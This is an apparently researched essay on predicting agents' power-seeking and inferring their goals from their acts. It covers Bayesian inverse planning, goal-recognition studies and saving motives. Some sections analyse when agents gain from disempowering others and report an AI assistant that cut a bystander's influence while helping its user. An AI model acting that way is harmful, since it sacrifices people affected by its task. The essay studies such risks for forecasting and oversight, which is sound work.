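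We can check this with the singer. If two parts are on offer and auditioning is free and safe, she auditions with probability 2/3. Suppose she also likes or dislikes ambition itself, and that liking it adds 0.5 to the value of auditioning while disliking it subtracts 0.5. She then auditions with probability 0.96 if she likes ambition and 0.21 if she dislikes it. If the two are equally likely, the average is 0.58. If the effect is only 0.2 either way, the average is 0.65. If it is 1 either way, her attitude to ambition alone determines her choice, and the average is exactly 1/2.

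Tarsney's reply works in this example, though the observer can predict little when feelings about power are strong. The reply fails once the observer has a reason to expect aversion to power. If 90% of singers dislike ambition by 0.5 and the other 10% like it by 0.5, the probability falls to 0.28. Tarsney allows that future AI systems may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

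### When one agent's power costs another

In Tarsney's example of friends ordering a pizza, each friend could get any topping because the others would give way. They all happened to want mushrooms and green peppers, so nobody needed to give way. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things and won't give way, and thinks it would be valuable to work out when they have reason to disempower one another.

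Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, share a gate that opens only if both turn their keys. Each day, each is equally likely to want the gate open or shut, and turns the key only if he or she wants it open. The table shows the chance that each gets what he or she wants, before and after Ann takes Ben's key.

| Their wishes are | Each, with own key | Ann, with both keys | Ben, with none |
|---|---|---|---|
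| Always the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always opposite | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When the players' wishes are always opposite, their chances add up to 1 whoever holds the keys, which follows from Stavrianos's theorem if everyone plays as well as possible. Stavrianos suspects that if all players have identical rewards, each can have as much power as if everyone else were working for them. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesises a general relationship between how far agents' goals agree and how scarce power is, and the gate example fits this pattern.

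In the middle row, Ann has nothing against Ben, and his wishes are unrelated to hers. She still gains from taking his key, because he might not turn it when she wants to go through.

Whether she tries to take Ben's key depends on the risk. Suppose she wants the gate open today and thinks there is a probability *s* that Ben will too. If she leaves his key alone, the gate opens with probability *s*. If she tries to take it, she fails with probability *p* and the gate stays shut, so the gate opens with probability 1 − *p*. She should try only if *p* is less than 1 − *s*, the chance that Ben disagrees with her. If she is 90% sure of him, an 11% risk of failure is too high. If she is sure he will refuse, she should try however small her chance of success, unless she cares about something besides the gate.

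An agent can also reduce another's power even when doing so is of no use to it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an AI assistant in grids containing walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal square, and a new goal appeared elsewhere whenever one of them succeeded. The boxes blocked anyone's way, and the assistant could move them. It didn't know anyone's goal, so Yang and colleagues trained it to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affected what happened next.

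They measured the bystander's empowerment in the same way. If four equally likely sequences of moves would lead the bystander to four different states, its empowerment is 2 bits. If the boxes are placed so that all four sequences lead to the same state, its empowerment is 0 bits. They then compared the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence in 27% to 96% of the grids. Yang and colleagues designed the grids to bring out such conflicts, so we can't infer from these figures how common they are elsewhere. Even on the same layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so an observer couldn't have predicted the harm from the layout alone. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues also proved that the bystander loses influence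 overall if it loses more from the assistant's choices that help the user at the bystander's expense than it gains from everything else. To apply this result, an observer would still have to find out how often the assistant makes such choices.

### How the others respond

The bystanders in these grids never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. Real people can hide their keys, change the lock or offer a deal, and an agent that foresees these responses will choose differently.

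Suppose an agent can keep what it has or make a bid for power that would let it choose among nine other outcomes, with failure worth 0. If nobody resists, the bid fails with probability 0.1, and the earlier formula gives a probability of 0.81 that the agent makes it. If others resist, the bid fails with probability 0.6, and the probability that the agent makes it falls to 0.36. An observer who thinks resistance is as likely as not should average the two and forecast 0.585. In this model, the forecast is the same whether the agent knows in advance if others will resist or is as unsure as the observer, because each equal increase in the risk of failure lowers the forecast by the same amount.

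Other agents can also make it dangerous to do nothing. Suppose that if the agent makes no bid, there is a probability *q* that somebody else takes what it has and leaves it with an outcome worth 0. Keeping what it has is now worth only (1 − *q*)*U*. As long as *q* is no greater than *p*, the forecast becomes

$$P(\text{it makes the bid})=\frac{1-p}{1-q}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.5 and nine alternatives, the probability that the agent makes its bid is 0.72, twice the probability when doing nothing is safe. If doing nothing is as risky as bidding, the two risks cancel out and the probability returns to 0.9.

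The agent's goals are equally uncertain in all these cases. The forecast doubles only because the agent expects others to take what it has, and would double even if that expectation were wrong.

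## Inferring ends from observed acts

The forecasts so far were for agents that nobody had observed. Once an agent has acted, an observer can ask which goals would have made that act likely and revise the prior over its goals. Baker and colleagues call this *inverse planning*, because it reverses the planner's task of working out what to do to reach a goal.

The revision follows Bayes' rule. For an observed act *a* and a possible end *g*,

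$$P(g\mid a)\propto P(a\mid g)\,P(g)$$

The observer multiplies the prior probability of each end by the probability of the act given that end, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. To get *P(a | g)*, the observer assumes that the agent plans roughly rationally. The usual way to make this exact is the choice rule introduced earlier, known as the *Boltzmann rule*:

$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q_g(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q_g(a'))}$$

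As before, *Q<sub>g</sub>(a)* is the expected value of act *a*, less its cost, for an agent with end *g*, and *β* measures how reliably the agent picks better acts. The sum is over every act available to the agent. At *β* = 0, the agent's acts give no evidence about its ends. The higher *β* is, the more an act counts against an end it serves inefficiently.

Before she acts, the stranger in the mining town is a prospector with probability 0.5, a haulier with probability 0.3 and a painter with probability 0.2. On her first morning she can visit the assay office, where people have ore tested, the freight depot, or a hill with a fine view. If the place that suits her purpose is worth 1 more to her than either of the others, and *β* = 2, she goes there with probability 0.787 and to each of the others with probability 0.107. She climbs the hill. Multiplying the prior probability of each occupation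 by the probability that someone in it would climb the hill gives 0.157 for painting, 0.053 for prospecting and 0.032 for haulage, so the probability that she is a painter rises from 0.2 to 0.65.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes this method from two related ones. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be roughly optimal. *Plan recognition* picks from a list of possible goals by working out the best plan for each.

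### How people judge a moving figure's goal

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. The experimenters described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the three. They paused the animation at 99 points and asked how likely each goal was.

A wall stood in the dot's way, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. When the wall was solid, a dot that went around it might equally well have been going to A or B. When a gap offered a short cut to B, people who saw the dot take the same path around the wall thought B less likely, because the dot had passed up a better way of reaching it.

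In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete paths to a single visible goal and then predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared these judgments with four models, each with its own assumption about goals. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

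| Assumption about the goal | Judged during the path | Judged afterwards | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It can include one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is wherever the last move pointed | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No single assumption about an agent's goals works best in every case. When a dot suddenly turned, people judging its goal allowed for the possibility that the goal had changed. But an observer who explains every detour as a change of goal can't predict the next journey. In the third experiment, some dots took detours through the same spot from several starting points. People concluded that the dots wanted to visit that spot and expected them to do so again. They didn't draw this conclusion when a wall explained the detour, or when the detours had no spot in common.

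An observer could explain any path perfectly by adding enough stops to the supposed goal. But a goal with more stops has a lower prior probability, so under Bayes' rule it becomes more probable than a simpler goal only if it makes the observed path much more likely.

The correlations are high, but they measure agreement with people, not accuracy. Baker and colleagues showed that people judge the goals of simple figures roughly as the rule prescribes, but both people and the rule could still be bad at judging real agents.

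### Recognising plans with a standard planner

A test of accuracy needs agents whose goals the experimenters know. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), ran one using ordinary planning software. For each possible goal, they had the planner find the cheapest plan that included the observed acts and the cheapest plan that didn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

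$$P(\text{observed acts}\mid g)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\Delta)}$$

An act is likely if leaving it out would make the goal more expensive to reach, and unlikely if including it would.

In one example, an agent moves across a grid towards one of six places. A sideways or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs about 1.41. After six moves, the agent could reach place A at a total cost of 11.24, but another route would have cost 8.07, so Δ is 3.17. For place C, Δ is only 0.83. With *β* = 1, the observed moves have a probability of 0.04 if the agent wants A and 0.30 if it wants C. If A and C were equally likely at the start, C is now about 7.5 times as likely as A.

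The agent finally reaches a third place, E, by a path that isn't the shortest route to any of the six places. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method, from *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), kept only the goals for which some optimal plan fitted the observed acts, so it would have rejected all six, including E.

An act is stronger evidence for a goal that requires it than for one that merely permits it. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes one step forward, and its possible destinations are straight ahead, ahead to the left and ahead to the right. The step lies on a shortest route to all three. But an agent going left or right could just as well have stepped sideways first, so the destination straight ahead becomes the most likely.

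Ramírez and Geffner tried the method in six settings. In one, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When the observer saw only a tenth of the agent's acts, the true word was always among those rated most likely, but on average six words tied for first place. With half the acts, about two tied, and with all of them, there was nearly always a single top word. These calculations took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but the true word never came first with a tenth of the acts, and came first only 73% of the time with all of them.

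These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The true goal was always on the list, the observer knew exactly what each act would do, and in four of the six settings, including the blocks, the observed acts came from optimal plans. The method also considers only the best plan that includes the observed act and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the act, the act should have a probability of about 1/4, but the method gives it 1/2.

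### Language models as observers

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models similar problems, which had an average of about 14 candidate goals each. They compared the models with a method that ranks each goal by the share of its *landmarks* the observer has seen. Landmarks are acts that any plan for a goal must include.

The landmark method included the true goal among its top choices 45% of the time when given a tenth of the acts, and 99% of the time when given all of them. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 went from 47% to 79%, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B from 67% to 97%, and the older GPT-4o from 44% to 45%. GPT-4o had a reasonable prior from its general knowledge but hardly revised it when given more acts.

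GPT-OSS-20B's early lead comes partly from the scoring rule, which counts an answer as correct whenever the true goal is among those tied for first. After a tenth of the acts, GPT-OSS-20B had an average of 4.9 goals tied for first, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method.

Observers can also learn from examples how agents behave. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports how often four trained systems correctly guessed an agent's goal from part of its path. The best was right 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 59% after nine tenths. It did about as well on agents that were not in its training data. It was usually wrong until well past the halfway point, which is late for anyone who wants to predict what the agent will pick up along the way.

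### Inferring beliefs along with goals

In these studies, the observer could usually assume that the agent knew its surroundings. An agent acts on what it believes, so an observer who isn't sure what it believes has to infer both things together. If *b* is a possible belief, Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(g,b\mid a)\propto P(a\mid g,b)\,P(g,b)$$

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version in which the agent's beliefs change at each step as it sees more.

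Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people infer ends from observed acts. In one example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. He walks past it and round a building to a second parking space, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then turns back and eats at the Korean one. A Mexican truck sometimes comes to campus, but it isn't there that day.

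People who watched this inferred that the student liked Lebanese food least and Mexican food best, even though the Mexican truck never appeared on the screen. They also said he had probably expected to find it behind the building.

Sixteen participants judged 73 such scenes. A model that inferred beliefs and desires together correlated at 0.91 with their judgments of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with those of what he had believed. When Baker and colleagues changed the model to assume that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations fell to 0.72 and −0.02. It could no longer explain his walk as a search, so it got his desires wrong as well. When they assumed instead that walking took him no effort, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.10, because a detour is evidence that someone wants something only if the detour takes effort.

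The researchers made 78 scenes but left out five in which the student behaved irrationally. That was reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but a forecaster can't leave out agents that behave strangely.

### The same act, different goals

Suppose a man walks past a bakery without stopping. He may not be hungry, he may be hungry but not have noticed the bakery, or he may have noticed it, wanted a roll and absent-mindedly kept walking. An observer initially thinks he is hungry with probability 0.5 and that he will notice the bakery with probability 0.8, whether or not he is hungry. If he is hungry and notices it, he stops with probability 0.9. Otherwise, he does not stop.

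| Explanation | Before | Chance that he walks past | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is not hungry | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| He is hungry but didn't notice | 0.10 | 1 | 0.16 |
| He is hungry, noticed and kept walking | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The probability that he is hungry has fallen from 0.5 to 0.22. If the bakery were down a side street, where he would notice it one time in five, the probability would have fallen only to 0.45.

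The observer could reach a conclusion here only by assuming how often hungry people stop for food they have noticed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe a person using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and stupidity.

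Any reward function will fit any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs that fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the person wants.
- The person wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what he does at each moment, and always fails.

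A fourth pair reverses both halves of the sensible account of the person. In this version, the man who buys bread when he is hungry hates bread, and he is as bad at avoiding it as we thought he was good at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that describes the sensible pair already determines how the person behaves, and a few more instructions can turn that behaviour into one of the three absurd pairs. The shortest programs for the absurd pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Reversing both halves of a pair also takes little more than two minus signs. If that adds three bits to the program, and each bit halves the probability, the reversed pair starts out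 an eighth as likely as the original. Because the two pairs imply the same behaviour, watching the person will never change that ratio.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the size of each mistake to separate what people want from their mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of human bias would have to include the size of that difference. The absurd pairs don't need this detail because they treat either nothing or everything as a mistake.

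This argument is most troubling for someone who wants to help the agent, since a helper who accepted the reversed pair would take the man's bread away. It is less troubling for a forecaster, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation the model covers. All the pairs then give the same forecasts, so the forecaster can treat them as one, as with the frog's flies and black dots.

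The ambiguity does make forecasts less accurate when the forecaster has seen the agent in only a few situations. Suppose the man is about to reach a food stall too bright to miss, and would again stop nine times out of ten if he is hungry. A forecaster who saw him walk past the main-road bakery without stopping should put the probability that he stops at the stall at 0.20, while one who saw him do the same at the side-street bakery should put it at 0.41.

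### What can settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they don't come from watching the agent. People often agree about what other people want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption, and it can go badly wrong because it treats mistakes as independent, whereas people also repeat the same mistake. Suppose a woman who wants to give up smoking buys cigarettes ten days in a row. If the better option is worth 1 more and *β* = 1, the rule gives a 0.73 probability of buying them each day for someone who would rather smoke, and 0.27 for someone who would rather quit. Ten purchases therefore multiply the odds that she would rather smoke by about 22,000. But if one craving caused all ten, they are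 hardly stronger evidence than a single purchase.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) learns from examples, rather than assumes, how agents behave when they pursue each candidate goal, including their detours and bad habits. It then finds which of these patterns best fits the new agent. This raised the F<sub>1</sub> score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5 for agents with a consistent bias and by about 0.1 to 0.3 for agents that were only inefficient. For optimal agents, it did about as well as existing methods. But the method needs examples from agents whose goals are known, and nobody has these for a new kind of agent with unknown ends.

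Another remedy is to watch the agent in varied surroundings. If a roll is directly in front of the man, for example, he can't fail to notice it. If an agent always chooses optimally, an observer who saw its behavior in every possible environment could work out its reward function, apart from differences of scale that don't affect its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann credit this result to Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, but point out that it doesn't carry over to agents of unknown rationality, because a suitable planner can still reconcile any goal with everything the agent does. Varied surroundings therefore help only if the observer already accepts some limits on how an agent can go wrong.

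Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in new surroundings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Somebody then gives all the patients a second drug that corrects their blood pressure. An observer who knows all this may still be unable to predict which treatment the system will now choose.

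Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, two of which already had good blood pressure. Before the new drug, treatment 1 worked for three types and treatment 0 for two. The system has no data on how the other three types would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, so it has to rely on its own theory. Bellot and colleagues give two theories that fit all its data.

| | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
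|---|---|---|
| Before the drug, on either theory | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the drug, on the first theory | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the drug, on the second theory | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

An observer who has seen only the system's choices and their results can't tell which theory it holds, and so can't predict what it will do. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in cases like this. Ruling one out is easier when the new conditions were common in the old surroundings. For example, if nearly all the patients had already had good blood pressure, the drug would have changed little.

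An observer may also have evidence besides behaviour, such as an agent's code. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has strong cards, and she stays in the hand even though Bob is betting as though his are stronger. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his behaviour that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. These goals are opposites in this game, but both explain what she did. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to confirm that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning.

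Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, recorded 3,194 moves by GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a small grid, where it had to fetch a key to open a door. They used the Boltzmann rule to estimate how much the model valued each position. They also trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on its internal activity to detect where it was and whether it had the key.

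The estimated values predicted only 45% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The probes and the model's own reports helped explain why. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, then walked into it. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model didn't know about the wall, or even that it liked walls.

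Okcu and colleagues also measured how much less value each move had than the best move given what the model seemed to believe. This gap averaged 0.47 before the model reasoned in writing about its move and 0.27 afterwards, although the probes became worse at reading its position. Its moves therefore became more consistent with its apparent beliefs without those beliefs becoming more precise. Such internal evidence can help distinguish a strange goal from a failure to act on an ordinary one, but a probe can find information that the model isn't using, and Okcu and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause of each mistake.

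### From revised ends to a new forecast

Once the observer has revised the probabilities of the ends, they replace the prior in the forecast. If *X* is an acquisition that the agent might make next, then

$$P(X\mid a)=\sum_g P(X\mid g)\,P(g\mid a)$$

Baker and colleagues used this calculation to model how people predicted the dots' new paths. It assumes that the first act helps predict the second only through what it reveals about the agent's end. If the act also reveals what the agent believes, as with the man and the bright food stall, the observer has to sum over beliefs as well.

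Before the stranger climbed the hill, the observer forecast a 0.71 chance that she would seek a truck, based on chances of 0.9 if she was a prospector, 0.8 if she was a haulier and 0.1 if she was a painter. After the climb, the forecast depends on how purposefully the observer thinks she chose where to spend the morning.

| *β* | Chance that she is a painter | Chance that she buys a truck |
|---|---|---|
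| 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

An observer who doesn't know *β* can't simply average the last column, because the walk is also evidence about *β*. Suppose *β* = 0 and *β* = 5 seemed equally likely beforehand. A stranger who chooses at random climbs the hill with probability 1/3, while a purposeful one does so with probability 0.20, since she probably isn't a painter. The walk therefore raises the probability that she chooses at random from 0.50 to 0.62, and the forecast for the truck is 0.49 rather than the simple average of 0.42. In general, an act that seems odd given the prior is evidence of both an unexpected goal and a careless agent.

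Repeated observation can improve the prior. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) estimates how often an agent pursues each goal across past encounters, and uses those frequencies as the prior for the next one. If an observer has seen a neighbour drive to the timber yard on most Saturdays, his first turn out of the driveway is enough to suggest that he is going to buy planks.

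A forecaster might predict an agent's behaviour without inferring its goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short Python programs that could have produced the agent's behaviour. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the programs that best predict what the agent did, and running the most likely ones shows what it might do next. This method suits agents that follow routines, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a routine reflects a goal or a bad habit. But a program that only records a neighbour's Saturday drive to the timber yard is no help once the yard closes. An observer who knows that he is building a shed can predict that he will look for planks somewhere else.

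If painters were as likely as hauliers to buy trucks, the walk up the hill would still suggest that the stranger is a painter, but it would hardly change how likely we think she is to buy a truck. For the same reason, we would learn little about why she came from seeing her buy one.

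## What the pursuit of general-purpose resources reveals about ends

The acts that are easiest to predict without knowing an agent's ends also reveal the least about those ends. They are likely whatever the agent wants, so seeing one hardly changes the relative probabilities of the possible ends.

Suppose a woman has just left school, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want to farm, to sail round the world or to open a puppet theatre. All three cost money. The observer expects her to take a paid job with probability 0.9 if she wants to farm, 0.85 if she wants to sail and 0.8 if she wants the theatre. She takes a job, and later she buys seed. The observer had given her buying seed a probability of 0.6 if she wanted to farm and 0.05 otherwise, whether or not she had a job.

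| End | At first | After she takes a job | After she also buys seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Sailing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Puppet theatre | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The observer could have predicted with probability 0.85 that the agent would take the job, but learned almost nothing about her goal when she did. Her buying seed nearly settled what the goal was, but even after she took the job, the observer would have given only a 24% chance that she would buy any.

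Bayes' rule puts an exact limit on what a predictable act can show. Since *P(X | g)* can't be more than 1,

$$P(g\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid g)\,P(g)}{P(X)}\le\frac{P(g)}{P(X)}$$

If the observer expected an act with probability 0.85, seeing it can therefore multiply the probability of any end by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The job could not have raised the probability of farming above 0.39, whatever the three likelihoods had been.

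Watching her work for longer might not help much. If she decided afresh each month whether to work, with the same probabilities, ten months of work would raise the probability that she wanted to farm to 0.53. If all ten months came from one decision, like the smoker's ten purchases, they would be no better evidence than one month. The observer would learn more if she turned down every job, because the probability that she wanted the theatre would then rise to 0.44, but the observer sees only a 15% chance of that.

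An act can also be surprising without being informative. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), Jern, Lucas and Kemp asked students to rank 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked sweet X. Students gave a low rank to taking a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with a single sweet, since almost anyone would do that. They gave the highest rank to taking X alone over a bag of four other sweets. In another case, all four available bags contained X. A random chooser would pick any particular bag only a quarter of the time, but the choice is no evidence about whether the chooser likes X.

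The students' average rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that used Bayes' rule. The correlation was −0.51 for a model based only on how likely the choice would be for someone who liked X best, and 0.74 for one based only on how unlikely the choice was overall. Even if a goal would explain an act well, an observer still has to consider how many other goals would explain it too.

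Some goal-recognition programs use a rough version of this rule. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) weights each landmark, or unavoidable step, by how few of the candidate goals share it. A landmark for only one goal counts fully, and one that four goals share counts a quarter as much. Under Bayes' rule, a step equally likely under every goal would count for nothing.

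### Why so many acts look alike

In a 2022 essay, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defines the *motivator set* of a means as the set of ends that could plausibly lead an agent to pursue it. A convergent means has a large motivator set, so an observer who learns only that an agent is pursuing it can rule out very few of the agent's possible ends.

Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a farmer who turns the earth, sows seed, pulls up weeds, sprays for pests and puts up a fence. Each step makes an observer more confident that the farmer wants a crop. But the farmer would weed the field in much the same way whether he meant to eat the crop or sell it, so the observer can't learn which he intends by watching him weed.

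The problem is worse when a resource is *fungible*, meaning that one unit or kind of it can easily replace another. Two similar pieces of gold are fungible because they can do the same jobs. Kinds of energy that do different jobs can also be fungible if one can be converted into another. For example, melted butter won't charge a phone, but you could eat the butter and then crank a generator.

A medieval farmer had few ways to convert energy. He couldn't heat his house with an ox or grind wheat with sunlight, so a neighbour who saw him looking for an ox could guess that he had a field to plough. Someone who pays for electricity today might want it for almost anything. Benson-Tilsen points out that agents with many different ends have reason to make a resource like energy easier to convert, and that each improvement gives more agents a reason to improve it further. If so, an agent's choice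 of energy source should become weaker evidence of its ends over time.

He also argues that the means an agent is pursuing will tend to be especially widely shared, because of a statistical effect called the *inspection paradox*. Suppose buses arrive at random, six minutes apart on average, and passengers turn up at a steady rate. A bus that follows a long gap picks up more people. Only about 37% of buses follow a gap of more than six minutes, but they carry about 74% of the passengers, so most passengers ride on a crowded bus even though most buses aren't crowded.

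Suppose ten people have ten different ends, and each needs money and one other thing that nobody else needs. Only one of the eleven means, money, is shared. But each person pursues two means, so an observer who picks a person at random, and then one of that person's pursuits at random, will pick money half the time.

Benson-Tilsen asks how close an agent could get to a randomly chosen goal using only means that many other agents would use. He doesn't know, but suspects that it could get quite close, because much of the difficulty lies in having the right ideas, and ideas that help with one goal tend to help with others. This probably fits some goals better than others. A child who wants to be a concert violinist, for example, can't put off learning the violin until after acquiring more general skills and resources.

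An observer can still learn something about an agent's ends from the form of resource it chooses, how much it acquires, when it stops, what it spends the resource on, and which ends acquiring the resource would damage. All of this evidence is weaker if the agent has a reason to hide its ends.

### The form of the resource

Benson-Tilsen describes a traveller who arrives in a foreign country and changes a few hundred dollars into the local currency. The traveller probably plans to make some small purchases nearby, since changing the money would otherwise not be worth the fee. Someone who buys gold to keep at home may be worried that ordinary money will collapse. These inferences work because changing money and storing gold are inconvenient. If people could swap dollars, pesos and gold instantly and for free, it would hardly matter which they held.

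Economists have long faced the same difficulty with household savings. A dollar put aside for a medical emergency will go to the saver's children if the emergency never comes, so Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, in *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, argue that the two motives "cannot generally be distinguished". In their model, households aged 30 to 60 that don't care about leaving an inheritance save 14.0% of their income, mostly in case they live long, earn little or fall ill. Adding a strong desire to leave money to heirs raises this only to 15.2%. So an economist could forecast a household's saving rate fairly well without knowing whether it cared about its heirs, but couldn't use the rate to find out whether it did.

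How people hold their wealth is better evidence of what they want it for. An *annuity* pays its owner an income for life, so it protects against outliving one's savings but leaves nothing to heirs. Long-term care insurance covers costs such as nursing homes, which averaged about $84,000 a year in the United States in 2010. Retirees who cared only about their own comfort could buy insurance and spend more of their savings. But only about 5% of American retirees buy annuities, and about 10% buy care insurance.

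*Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018) found that a model in which people have no desire to leave money could explain why middle-class retirees spend their savings so slowly, or why so few of them buy long-term care insurance, but not both. When people in the model feared high care costs enough to save as much as real retirees do, they bought far too much insurance, and when they feared them little enough to go without insurance, they saved far too little. A model in which people also valued leaving money fitted both facts, because savings not needed for care still go to someone the saver cares about.

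What an agent's pursuit of resources reveals about its ends depends on what else the agent could have chosen. Insurers would reject an estimated 12% to 23% of 65-year-olds who applied for long-term care insurance, and the policies pay out only about 82 cents for each dollar of premiums. An observer who ignored these obstacles would overestimate how much people without insurance cared about leaving money to their heirs.

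### Ends that the act would damage

An observer can also ask which ends an acquisition would make harder to achieve. In another of Benson-Tilsen's examples, a hated regime will seize whatever crops a farmer grows. If the farmer plants a field anyway, his main aim probably isn't to avoid feeding the regime. Similarly, people who put everything they own into an annuity probably don't have a strong desire to leave an inheritance.

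This evidence can rule out an end altogether, but if the act was predictable, the ends it rules out must have had a low total probability beforehand. If the observer was 85% sure that the school-leaver would take a paid job, then the ends incompatible with taking one, such as keeping a vow of poverty, had a total probability of at most 15%.

How much an agent gives up affects how strongly its choice indicates a preference. In *Decision factors that support preference learning*, Jern and Kemp describe two people who each choose a bag containing one sweet, X. Alice could have had a bag of three other sweets instead, while Bob could have had any one of three bags with a single sweet in each. Participants thought that the person in Alice's position liked X more. With painful electric shocks in place of sweets, their model gives the opposite answer, because any sensible person would choose one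 shock over three, so Alice's choice is weak evidence that she finds shock X tolerable.

The farmer might not have heard that the regime plans to seize his crops, just as the man might not have noticed the bakery. An agent with several ends may also accept some damage to one for the sake of another, so the observer can usually conclude only that the damaged end wasn't the most important one.

### How much it acquires and when it stops

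Even when an observer is nearly certain that an agent will seek some of a resource, as with the clerk who wanted money, the observer can still learn about the agent's goals from how much it seeks. For example, a farmer who plants forty acres of rhubarb probably intends to sell it, because one household can't eat that much.

Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2025), in *Saving Motives over the Life-Cycle*, used how much people save and when to separate motives that look the same after retirement. They built two models of people over 70. In one, people cared more about guarding against risk and less about leaving money, and in the other the reverse. Both models matched the target path of wealth in old age about equally well. When the same preferences were used to simulate whole lives, people in the first model reached retirement with too much wealth, while those in the second had too little because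 they had saved almost nothing when young.

The two models also differed in when people claimed their state pension. Claiming at 62, the earliest age allowed, means a smaller pension for life, so waiting is like buying an annuity. In the first model 7% of people claimed at 62, and in the second 50% did, compared with 41% in reality.

But it is still hard to say how much of a person's saving serves each end, because one dollar can serve two ends and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm attribute 70% of wealth at retirement to the desire to leave money. In the model of Dynan and colleagues, adding that desire raised the saving rate by just 1.2 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from the method. Dynan and colleagues added the desire to leave money last, when fear of emergencies already accounted for most of the saving, while Pashchenko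 and Porapakkarm removed the motives in every possible order and averaged the results.

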